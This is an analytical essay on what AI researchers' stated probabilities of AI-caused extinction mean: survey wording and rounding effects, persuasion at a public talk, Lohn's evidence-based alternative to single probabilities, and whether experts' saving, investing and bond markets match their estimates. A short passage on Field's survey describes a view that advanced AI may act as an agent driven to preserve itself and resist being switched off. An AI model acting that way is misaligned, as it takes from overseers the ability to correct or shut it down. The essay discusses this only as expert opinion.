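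Most of the people contacted never answered, and they may think differently from those who did. The 15% in the table comes from a reader's comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). The reader suspects that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The 2016 team kept the topic out of its invitation to reduce this kind of bias, and the 2023 team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Comparing response rates can show whether senior researchers, for example, are under-represented, but it can't show whether unworried researchers are. Portfolio adds that the surveys probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies, who publish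 less and less at these conferences.

Researchers surveyed about the chance of AI wiping out humanity gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all said some version of "researchers think there is a 5% chance", although the respondents shared no such belief.

### Dates that depend on the wording

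AI Impacts asks in two formats when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. With fixed probabilities, a respondent says how many years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed years, she says how likely it is to arrive within, for instance, 10, 20 and 50 years. If she has a settled opinion, it shouldn't matter which format she gets. Someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about 50%, and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

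In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put the even chance 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. More than 1,700 people answered, and AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The published date of 2047, about 24 years after the survey, combines the two results and falls between them.

Some of the gap may come from the analysis. Each respondent gives three points, and the team fits a smooth curve to them, then averages the curves. The two formats ask for points from different parts of the curve, and Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Even so, Grace and colleagues concluded after the first survey that their respondents did not treat the formats as equivalent.

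Researchers asked about jobs instead of tasks give much later dates. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. But in 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. In the 2024 survey, the gap was still 56 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and jobs differ. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science continues without major disruption. They first asked the people answering about jobs when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" don't. A third method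 gave an earlier date than either. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and at that rate the median area would reach that level in 19 years.

These people work on AI and seem to have plenty of opinions about its progress but no ready-made date, so they work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

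This affects any P(doom) with a deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks high-level machine intelligence would bring a 20% chance of extinction soon after it arrived. If one question format leads her to put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 50% and the other leads her to say 25%, her P(doom) for 2040 could be about 10% or about 5%, even if she has a firm opinion about the danger.

### Two medians and no inconsistent person

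The 2022 medians could arise even if everyone was consistent, as an example with six hypothetical researchers shows. Each of them thinks extinction from any AI cause is at least as likely as extinction through loss of control, as logic requires.

| Researcher | Any AI cause | Loss of control | Question she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 1% | Any AI cause |
| Bea | 5% | 3% | Any AI cause |
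| Cleo | 20% | 15% | Any AI cause |
| Dora | 8% | 5% | Loss of control |
| Edie | 12% | 10% | Loss of control |
| Fay | 40% | 30% | Loss of control |

Ada, Bea and Cleo put the probability of catastrophe from any AI cause at 2%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 5%. Dora, Edie and Fay put the probability of catastrophe from loss of control at 5%, 10% and 30%, so their median is 10%. The medians conflict only because the second group happens to be more worried. If all six had answered both questions, the medians would have been 10% for any AI cause and 7.5% for loss of control.

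This explanation gets weaker as the groups grow, because two large random groups will be about equally worried. Groups of 149 and 162 are small enough for chance to matter. In 2023 the groups had 1,321 and 661 members, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. The answers differed less than those medians suggest, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least 10%. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

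The order was the same in both surveys, so the wording may well have a real effect. People may find a catastrophe more likely once the question describes how it could happen. In that case, some respondents would have contradicted themselves if AI Impacts had asked them both questions, at least until they noticed. This framing effect would suggest that their figures were partly improvised, but it would not show that they had already held two incompatible opinions.

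When asked about the next hundred years, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% when the question had no time limit. A lower figure makes sense for a shorter period, and people who were just writing down a number that sounded serious would have had no reason to adjust it.

Another pair of results from 2023 is harder to explain by chance. Nearly all the respondents divided 100% among the five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, and they gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. The 1,321 of them who also received the general extinction question gave an average of 16.2%. For the first question, respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, which should make a catastrophe more likely, yet their average was lower.

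Some of them may regard severe disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad, in which case their answers are consistent. Others probably gave extinction a lower probability because they had to fit four other outcomes into the same 100%. Someone who writes 30% when asked only about the worst outcome may give it less when she has to assign probabilities to all the outcomes together.

### Round numbers and coin tosses

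The 2023 figures also show how much people round. The median on the general extinction question was 5%, so at least half the respondents said 5% or less, and 47% said 10% or more. At most about 3% can have given an answer between 5% and 10%. Either hardly any AI researchers have a credence in that range, which would be odd, or they report it as 5% or 10%. Many of them may have no credence precise enough to distinguish 7% from 5% or 10%.

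Because of this rounding, the median can double when few people change their minds. On the three extinction questions together, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. That shift of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A newspaper could truthfully report that researchers' typical estimate of the risk had doubled, but its readers would imagine a much bigger change of opinion than had occurred.

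Rounding can distort small probabilities more than large ones. If a form asks for a percentage, a researcher who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand has to write 0.01%, which looks overly precise beside everyone else's whole numbers. If she rounds up to 1%, she overstates her estimate a hundredfold. If the form said "1 in ___", she could write 10,000 as easily as 100.

An answer of 50% may not be an estimate. Some people give it because they have weighed the arguments and found them evenly balanced, but others say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He may mean the comparison literally, but we say 50% about a coin because we know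 a great deal about coins, while many people say it about AI because they know very little about the odds.

A few answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can raise a survey's mean considerably. If one respondent in seven (an invented share) gave such an answer, those answers alone would contribute about seven points to the mean. That is roughly the gap between the 16.2% average on the extinction question and the 9% average when respondents divided probability among all possible futures.

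People may also repeat a number they have heard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. A language model can produce 10% because many people give that number in the text it learned from. A busy researcher who has read the same articles can also repeat it, and her answer would then reflect what she had read more than what she had worked out.

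Many researchers would not mention extinction unless asked for a number. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A researcher who spent a summer coding thousands of such answers by hand says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents' worries were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. These findings are compatible with a median of 10%, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something else. But they do suggest that many respondents had only a vague worry until the questionnaire asked them for a percentage.

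### How far argument moves people

People's opinions should also change in response to some arguments, but not all. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

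They adapted AI Impacts' general extinction question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges to choose from. Before the talk, the median answer was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip" on the form. Researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5%. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are presumably more worried than most, and the added assumption would raise anyone's estimate. The ranges may also have raised the answers, because five of the seven were above 20%. Someone with no firm opinion who picked one near the middle of the list would have given a very high number.

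After the event the median was 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 went up and 6 went down. How much they already knew made a large difference. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments went up and none went down, while none of the ten who called themselves experts went up and two went down.

The newcomers' first answers were evidently easy to change, but they could still have been real beliefs. People ought to reconsider when they hear a new argument, and those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But people who have just heard an hour of warnings may feel some pressure to sound alarmed, even when they answer anonymously. Kestin and Soares measured the change straight away, so the newcomers may have returned to their first answers within a week.

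Before the talk, people who had barely encountered the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew them well. A reader therefore can't tell from a stated probability how much thought went into it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave participants months instead of an hour to answer. Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters and dozens of experts to estimate the chance that AI makes humanity extinct by 2100, and to debate their estimates with one another. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Specialists in existential risk as a whole gave 4.75%. The estimates had changed little by the end of the debate.

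If these people had made up their numbers on the spot, good arguments would probably have changed them more easily. The persistence of the numbers suggests that they depended on something fairly stable. A later study of sceptics and a more concerned group suggests that this may have been a difference in outlook that goes well beyond AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the sceptics gave 0.1% and the concerned group 25%. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, whereas the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A few months of discussion might not settle such differences.

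Both groups may also have held to their estimates for less flattering reasons. A superforecaster who moved to 5%, or a safety specialist who moved to 0.4%, would have been breaking with their group. They also risked little embarrassment by staying put, because they were unlikely to live to see an event that proved them wrong.

### Opinions that go together

If a stated probability reflects a real opinion, it should fit with the person's other opinions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, about a tenth of those he contacted, and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster regard AI as a tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expect advanced AI to behave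 more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Field's least concerned respondents also tended to know the least about concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% of all his respondents had either never heard of the term or only heard of it.

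The clusters are based on how far people agreed with statements, not on percentages, so they are only indirect evidence about P(doom). They suggest that many experts have a connected view of AI from which they could work out a number. For example, an expert could have a reason to say 1% or 20% depending on whether they think we can simply switch off a misbehaving system or expect it to resist.

Group loyalty could produce the same clusters. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also based. A newcomer to such a place may pick up both the terms and the fears from colleagues, like the hypothetical researcher whose estimate rose from 3% to 15% in the company of people who worried about AI.

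The optimists' answers in the 2023 survey don't fit well with a simple version of the loyalty theory. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If people used such numbers mainly to show which side they were on, we would expect optimists to put that probability close to zero. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. However, a form with five boxes may encourage people to put something in each, and some academics may want to appear moderate.

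Opinions about policy are less closely tied to the risk figures than one might expect. In the 2024 survey, 51% gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, only 34% chose a slower one, while 34% chose a faster one and 29% the current pace. So quite a few of those who gave at least 10% can't have wanted a slowdown. They may think that faster progress would cure diseases or help the right country win, or they may not have connected the two answers. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Many may have changed their minds after the events of that summer, but asking whether researchers favour slowing or stopping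 development is also different from asking which pace would make them most optimistic.

### Numbers that stand for ignorance

A respondent may write 10% because the form requires a number, when she would rather say that nobody knows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants to give respondents a way to say so. He argues that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two.

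In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. If someone asks how likely a star is, you might say 1/3, since you have seen a star on one of three sides. If they ask how confident the evidence allows you to be that a star will come up, the answer is 1/6, because you have seen a star on only one of the six sides. If they ask how plausible a star is, the answer is 4/6, because four of the six sides have or could have a star.

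Lohn calls the second answer Belief and the third Plausibility, terms he takes from an established mathematical theory of evidence. An expert divides her confidence into three parts that add up to 1. C is her certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N her certainty that there won't be, and I her ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N).

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives the three answers above. The probability of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would get (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't require a guess about the hidden sides.

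Two experts who both say 25% may therefore mean very different things, as Lohn shows with these figures.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert has a well-informed credence. The second has hardly any evidence either way, so her 25% is little more than a placeholder. A government might pay the first for advice on how much to spend on precautions, and the second to do more research.

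Experts who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on the strength of the evidence for it. The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are both compatible with a Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics think there is strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group thinks there is almost none. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The reasons the two groups gave suggest to him that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

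What the experts mean also matters when someone combines their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is simply ignorant about the rest, the question stays open only where both are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. But if each is certain that there will otherwise be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. One standard rule, Dempster's, discards the contradiction and rescales, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Another, Yager's, counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The analyst therefore has to know what the experts meant before deciding how to combine their figures.

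Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". People also have less practice with them than with probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. An expert who improvised her 10% may improvise these answers too, but she could say that she has little evidence either way, which she cannot express with a single percentage.

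Lohn also expects the new terms to catch on easily because people already use them, but people may not use them in his sense. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 64% of the 327 who answered disagreed. Under Lohn's definition, they would need strong evidence against such a catastrophe to call it implausible. Many probably meant that they didn't expect it to happen, so a policymaker who asks about plausibility without defining it may learn only whether the expert thinks the catastrophe is likely.

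## Whether people save, invest and plan as their numbers imply

Savings might seem to show what a researcher really expects, because they don't change with the wording of a survey, as her stated probability may. The headline of the Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) continues, "should I invest in a pension?" The line beneath it puts our odds of still being here at almost 90%.

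In November 2026, six people who work on AI safety told Business Insider how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether their fears had changed how they saved and invested. The Greek newspaper Ημέρα recounts the interviews in detail in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), and Mint and the Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, give shorter versions. The table adds the yearly hazard rate that each estimate implies if the danger is the same every year.

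| Researcher | Stated probability | Implied yearly hazard | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | 6.7% | Pays as much as he can into his pension |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Above 50% for extinction within ten years | Above 6.7% | Does not save for retirement |
| David Krueger, head of the non-profit Evitable | Above 50% for extinction, possibly within five years | Above 12.9%, if within five years | Spends no time planning his retirement |
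| Zvi Mowshowitz, AI analyst and founder of Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | About 5.8%, if all within 20 years | Plans for retirement much as he would anyway |
| Adam Gleave, head of the research group FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | About 0.5% over 30 years, but 1.7% over the next three | Saves more than before |
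| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | No figure for extinction | None | Has not changed his cautious investments |

Six people chosen by a reporter can show that an expert may combine a particular probability of catastrophe with a particular way of saving, but not how common that combination is. The choice may also be skewed, because someone who has given up on his pension makes a better story than someone who has never thought about it. Mint notes that Business Insider itself warned against treating the six as representative.

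### What a yearly hazard does to saving

To say whether any of these people is acting on his number, we need to know what the number implies. Economists describe a rational saver with a rule about the last pound she puts aside. Write u′(c) for how much an extra pound would add to her wellbeing in a year when she spends c. This falls as c rises, because a pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. Let r be the interest rate, h the yearly hazard, and β the weight she gives to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's. She is saving the right amount when

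u′(c today) = β(1 − h)(1 + r) u′(c next year).

The left side is what she loses by giving up a pound now. The right side is what she expects to gain next year, when the pound will have grown to 1 + r but will be useful to her only if she is alive. If the right side is bigger, she should save more.

In this rule, a hazard works much like a lower interest rate. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is a hazard of about 1.05% a year, so the saver should behave roughly as if her account paid one percentage point less interest. Interest rates have changed by more than that within a single year, and few savers abandoned their retirement plans.

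The effect grows over time. At a constant hazard, a 10% risk over ten years leaves an 81% chance of surviving for 20 years, while a 50% risk leaves a 25% chance. Suppose a worker will work for 20 more years and then be retired for ten, and her savings will double by the time she retires. Suppose also that her impatience cancels out the interest, and that an extra pound is worth twice as much to her when she spends half as much. If S is her chance of reaching retirement, then under the rule she should spend S times as much a year in retirement as she spends now.

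If she spends c a year now, her retirement will cost 10 × S × c. Since her savings double, she has to put aside only half of that over 20 working years, or 0.25 × S × c a year. The share of her income that she saves is therefore

0.25S / (1 + 0.25S).

She saves 20% of her income if she is sure to survive, about 17% if she puts extinction at 10% in ten years, and about 6% if she puts it at 50%. (The 17% assumes that the danger continues in the second decade. If it ends after the first, she saves about 18%.)

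So a person who believes the risk is 10% should hardly change her pension contributions, and an outsider could not detect the change because people's savings differ for so many other reasons. A person who believes the risk is 50% should cut her contributions a great deal, though not to nothing. She should cut them less if she dislikes poverty more. If an extra pound were worth four times as much to her when she spent half as much, she would save about 11% at the 50% estimate instead of 6%.

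### The same hazard and opposite decisions

Yampolskiy sounds much more pessimistic than Soares mostly because he chose a longer period. His 99.9% chance of extinction in a century is equivalent to 49.9% in ten years if the annual risk is constant, and Soares says "more than 50%" for ten years. They may expect the risk to change differently over time, but their figures imply almost the same chance of living to collect a pension in 20 years, about 25%, yet one contributes the maximum to his pension and the other contributes nothing.

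Yampolskiy's reason, as Ημέρα reports it, is that a 99.9% risk still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. His savings can matter to him only if he survives, but he gives up the money now either way, which is why 1 − h appears on only one side of the rule. If the worker in the example had a 0.1% chance of reaching retirement, she should save about 0.025% of her income, or £12.50 a year from a salary of £50,000. Yampolskiy's argument would apply equally to a 50% risk or a 99.9999% risk, so it doesn't determine how much he should save.

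His decision is easier to defend than his argument, because he doesn't need to survive for a century to use his pension. He is also comfortably off and avoids luxuries, so he gives up little by saving. Many American employers add to what their staff pay in. If an employer matched his contributions in full, each pound he paid in would immediately become two, and then four if the investment doubled over 20 years. With a 25% chance of being there to spend the money, his expected return would be the pound he put in, even before any tax relief. Without the match, it would be 50p.

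*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Soares telling a podcast in October, "I do not save for retirement right now." That seems consistent with his number. The 401(k), an American workplace pension, dates from his job at Google, which he left in 2014. People can't normally keep paying into a former employer's plan, so anyone who left when he did could also say they hadn't added to that account in a decade.

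IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* attributes the leader's decision to stop saving to his fear of extinction. But in *What does it do to your daily life*, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky confirm that they aren't putting money into 401(k)s and add that this "isn't very informative". Their other investments would support them even if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. By the saver's rule they are right, because an extra pound in retirement is worth little to someone who already has enough. Such a person might stop saving even with no fear of AI.

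The timing also counts against treating Soares's lack of pension contributions as evidence that he believes his estimate. He told the podcast that "at this point" he sees a better-than-even chance of extinction within ten years, but by then he had not contributed for about a decade. Unless he had a similar estimate when he stopped, his current one can't explain why he stopped.

Critics sometimes ask why Soares and Yudkowsky, if they expect everyone to die, don't take out enormous thirty-year loans and spend the money. The two answer that no bank would lend to them if they told the truth about their plans, and that they won't lie. Interest rates may be another reason. Leaving impatience aside, borrowing to spend looks attractive under the saver's rule only if (1 − h)(1 + r) is less than 1, which means an interest rate below h/(1 − h). At a hazard of 6.7%, that limit is about 7.2%. A cheap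 mortgage might fall below it, but most unsecured loans probably wouldn't. At Hubinger's 10% the limit is about 1.06%, and hardly anyone can borrow at that rate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and has an ordinary savings account and no huge debts is therefore acting as her estimate implies.

### Saving because AI may end wages

Gleave fears a catastrophe, which under the simple rule is a reason to save slightly less, but he saves more because he thinks superintelligent AI may destroy jobs and leave him without an income. He has bought shares in companies that supply computing power and memory chips for AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half of his portfolio in broad global index funds.

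An example shows how his reason can outweigh the danger. Suppose a saver has an 85% chance of surviving to some later date, and that her impatience again cancels out the interest. If she still has a job then, a pound will be worth as much to her as it is today. If AI has ended her wages and she can spend only a third as much, it will be worth three times as much. Say she puts the chance of that at 20% if she survives. A pound saved now is then worth

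0.85 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 1.19

pounds to her today, so she should save more. Without the threat to her wages it would be worth only 0.85, and she should save less. In this example any chance above about 9% of losing her wages is enough to reverse the effect of a 15% risk of extinction. It could not reverse Soares's. With only a 25% chance of survival, even the certainty of losing her wages would raise the value of a saved pound to just 0.75.

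Gleave's choice of shares fits this reasoning. They should do well if AI does, which is when he expects his work to be worth least. According to Dagens PS, he thinks that if AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money on the shares but have many years of earnings left to make up for it. The portfolio is good evidence that he expects AI to be important, but it provides almost no evidence about his 15% estimate, since an investor who had never worried about extinction could own the same shares.

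People might also neglect their pensions for different reasons, because they expect extinction, a war or wealth for everyone. *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (Marketplace, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into his 401(k). He thought the risk of some catastrophe was substantial over the longer term, and rather than spend the money, he wanted to keep it within reach in case of a war or other disaster. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were taking a more expensive holiday than usual and not saving for their children's college education. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about saving for retirement because AI will make everyone rich.

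Even a full retirement account may not show that its owner expects to grow old. A contributor to the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* points out that an American who puts after-tax income into a Roth account can withdraw her contributions whenever she likes. She may as well use one even if she is certain that the world will end by 2030. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, someone who does pay into a pension makes a similar point about access, and adds that savers will want the money if the world carries on much as it is. Another person still saves for retirement, but fear of AI has led them to spend more freely, throw more parties and give only to efforts to reduce existential risk, and their pension alone would not reveal these changes.

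### What interest rates reveal about investors

Everybody's savings together may be better evidence than one person's, which can mislead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the saver's rule to whole economies, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) summarises their argument. Investors have less reason to save if they think AI will soon make them much richer, or if they think it may kill them before they can spend the money. Borrowers must then offer more interest to persuade them to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Great uncertainty about the future has the opposite effect, because people save as a precaution.

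The rule can be turned round to show how large the effect might be. If an extra pound is worth twice as much to people who spend half as much, and g is the rate at which they expect their spending to grow, then

1 + r = (1 + g) / (β(1 − h)).

If β is 0.99 and g is 1%, the real interest rate would be about 2.0% with no danger of extinction. It would be about 3.1% if everybody accepted Hubinger's 10% in ten years, and about 9.3% if everybody accepted 50%. Long-term real rates in the United States have stayed far below 9% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so if the model is roughly right, investors as a whole can't have agreed with Soares. They might have agreed with Hubinger without anyone noticing, because many other things can move the interest rate by one point.

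A rate of 9.3% would not have proved that they feared extinction either, because the same formula gives that rate when spending grows about 8% a year and there is no danger. Low rates are also no evidence that Soares is insincere, since he and everyone who shares his fears hold too little of the world's money to set interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi look for changes in interest rates instead of their level. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model. If investors learn something about the future of AI on those dates, yields on American government bonds (the return from holding a bond until it is repaid) should move more than usual around then.

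Bond yields fell on average after a release, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Yields moved more than chance would usually explain in the three weeks before and after a release (p = 0.039, adjusted for the number of bonds tested). The result was weaker over six weeks either side (p = 0.132).

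Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The typical forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. A second test, which makes different assumptions about chance, gave p-values of 0.030 and 0.120. Thirty releases is a small sample. The pattern held when any one release was left out, but it lost statistical significance when certain pairs or trios were.

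In the simple model, investors who thought faster AI raised their risk of dying would demand higher interest, but bond yields fell after AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, an average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by about 0.098 points. The second figure is nearly a tenth of the yearly hazard implied by Hubinger's 10%, which is a large drop for a single release.

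They also test whether the extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with bonds of the same length whose payments rise with inflation. Both are worthless to their owners if everyone is dead, so a change in the probability of extinction should affect their prices in the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio changed for bonds of nine years or more. The evidence is only marginal at most lengths, but it suggests that investors changed their minds about something besides extinction.

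Wages may be part of the explanation. In a model by Maresca, which Andrews and Farboodi describe, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds then expect to have less to spend, so they accept a lower return even though the economy grows faster. This is close to Gleave's reason for saving more. Other economists have suggested that AI's gains go to rich people who save most of what they get, or that faster growth makes the government more likely to pay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. They think investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, which is a reasonable conclusion from the bond yields, but the yields aren't evidence that investors expect AI to kill them.

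### How large a mismatch is normal

An expert who saves more than their stated probability of catastrophe would justify is not necessarily insincere, since people's savings can fit poorly with beliefs they clearly hold. An American man in his early eighties has roughly a 6% or 7% chance of dying within a year, about the hazard that Soares's estimate implies. Many people of that age still hold a good part of their savings and spend them slowly, and we don't take this as evidence that they expect to live forever. They may worry about the cost of care, want to leave something to their children, or simply dislike watching the balance go down.

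The comparison with old people is imperfect, since an expert who fears extinction has one reason fewer to hold on to money: no children would be left to inherit it. But people can dislike spending their savings, or delay acting on what they believe, whether or not they have heirs. Nearly everyone is certain that they will die, yet many parents with a house and young children put off making a will for years, even though it takes only an afternoon.

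Critics make a similar complaint about climate scientists who fly to conferences. A climate scientist can answer that her flight makes almost no difference to the climate, whatever she believes about it. An AI researcher can't say the same about his pension, because he bears the whole cost of saving too much for a future he doesn't expect. A mismatch between his savings and his stated probability is therefore somewhat better evidence of what he believes than a scientist's flight is, though he could still have the same reasons as the old man or the parents.

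Mowshowitz is the hardest of the six to explain. If his 70% all falls within the next 20 years and means death, he has a 30% chance of surviving them. At those odds, the worker in the earlier example would save about 7% of her income instead of 20%. Yet Mowshowitz says he plans largely as he would have anyway. This may be partly because his 70% covers catastrophes as well as extinction, and he might need money after a catastrophe he survived. He also says that saving gives him and his family peace of mind, which benefits him now even if the world ends later. These are good reasons to save something, but whether they justify saving almost as much as someone with no fear of AI depends on how much he values peace of mind, which others can't judge.

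Krueger's decision not to have children seems stronger evidence that he believes his estimate than any pension choice would be, because he can't easily reverse it and no employer pays him to make it. If there were an even chance of extinction within five years, a child born today would be as likely as not to die before starting school. But for much of history nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and people who knew this still had them. Many people with no opinion about AI also choose not to have children. Neither Ημέρα nor Dagens PS makes clear how much Krueger's choice was due to his estimate and how much to the work he says he has devoted his life to.

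Saving is most informative about someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and soon, who would otherwise need the money, and whose employer adds nothing to it. Even then, it is better to track her saving as her estimate changes than to compare her with someone else. Suppose the worker in the example raises her probability of catastrophe within ten years from 2% to 50%, with no change in her job or family. She should cut her saving from about 19% of her income to about 6%. If two years later she has changed nothing, has no plans to, and can give no reason, that is real evidence that she isn't guided by the 50%. But if her estimate rises from 1% to 10%, she should cut her saving only from about 20% to about 17%, and an ordinary pay rise could hide the difference. Most experts' estimates are in the range where saving is least informative.

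## How pay, shares and reputation bear on the answers

Savings are poor evidence of what most experts believe, but an expert's job, shares and reputation can show which answers would benefit her. She might state a probability that benefits her without believing it. Or her belief might shift towards that probability, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and she would state it honestly.

An expert who misreports tells her audience one probability and uses another for her own plans, whereas an expert whose reasoning is motivated uses the same probability for both. The second expert may never have lied to herself. She may just have checked the alarming arguments for mistakes more carefully than the reassuring ones, or avoided the subject.

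The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he avoided the question. He feared that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could not look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He had once left Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* unread for a similar reason, having heard that everyone who finished it became a vegetarian. If a survey had reached him then, he might sincerely have given a low number because he had avoided the arguments that could have raised it.

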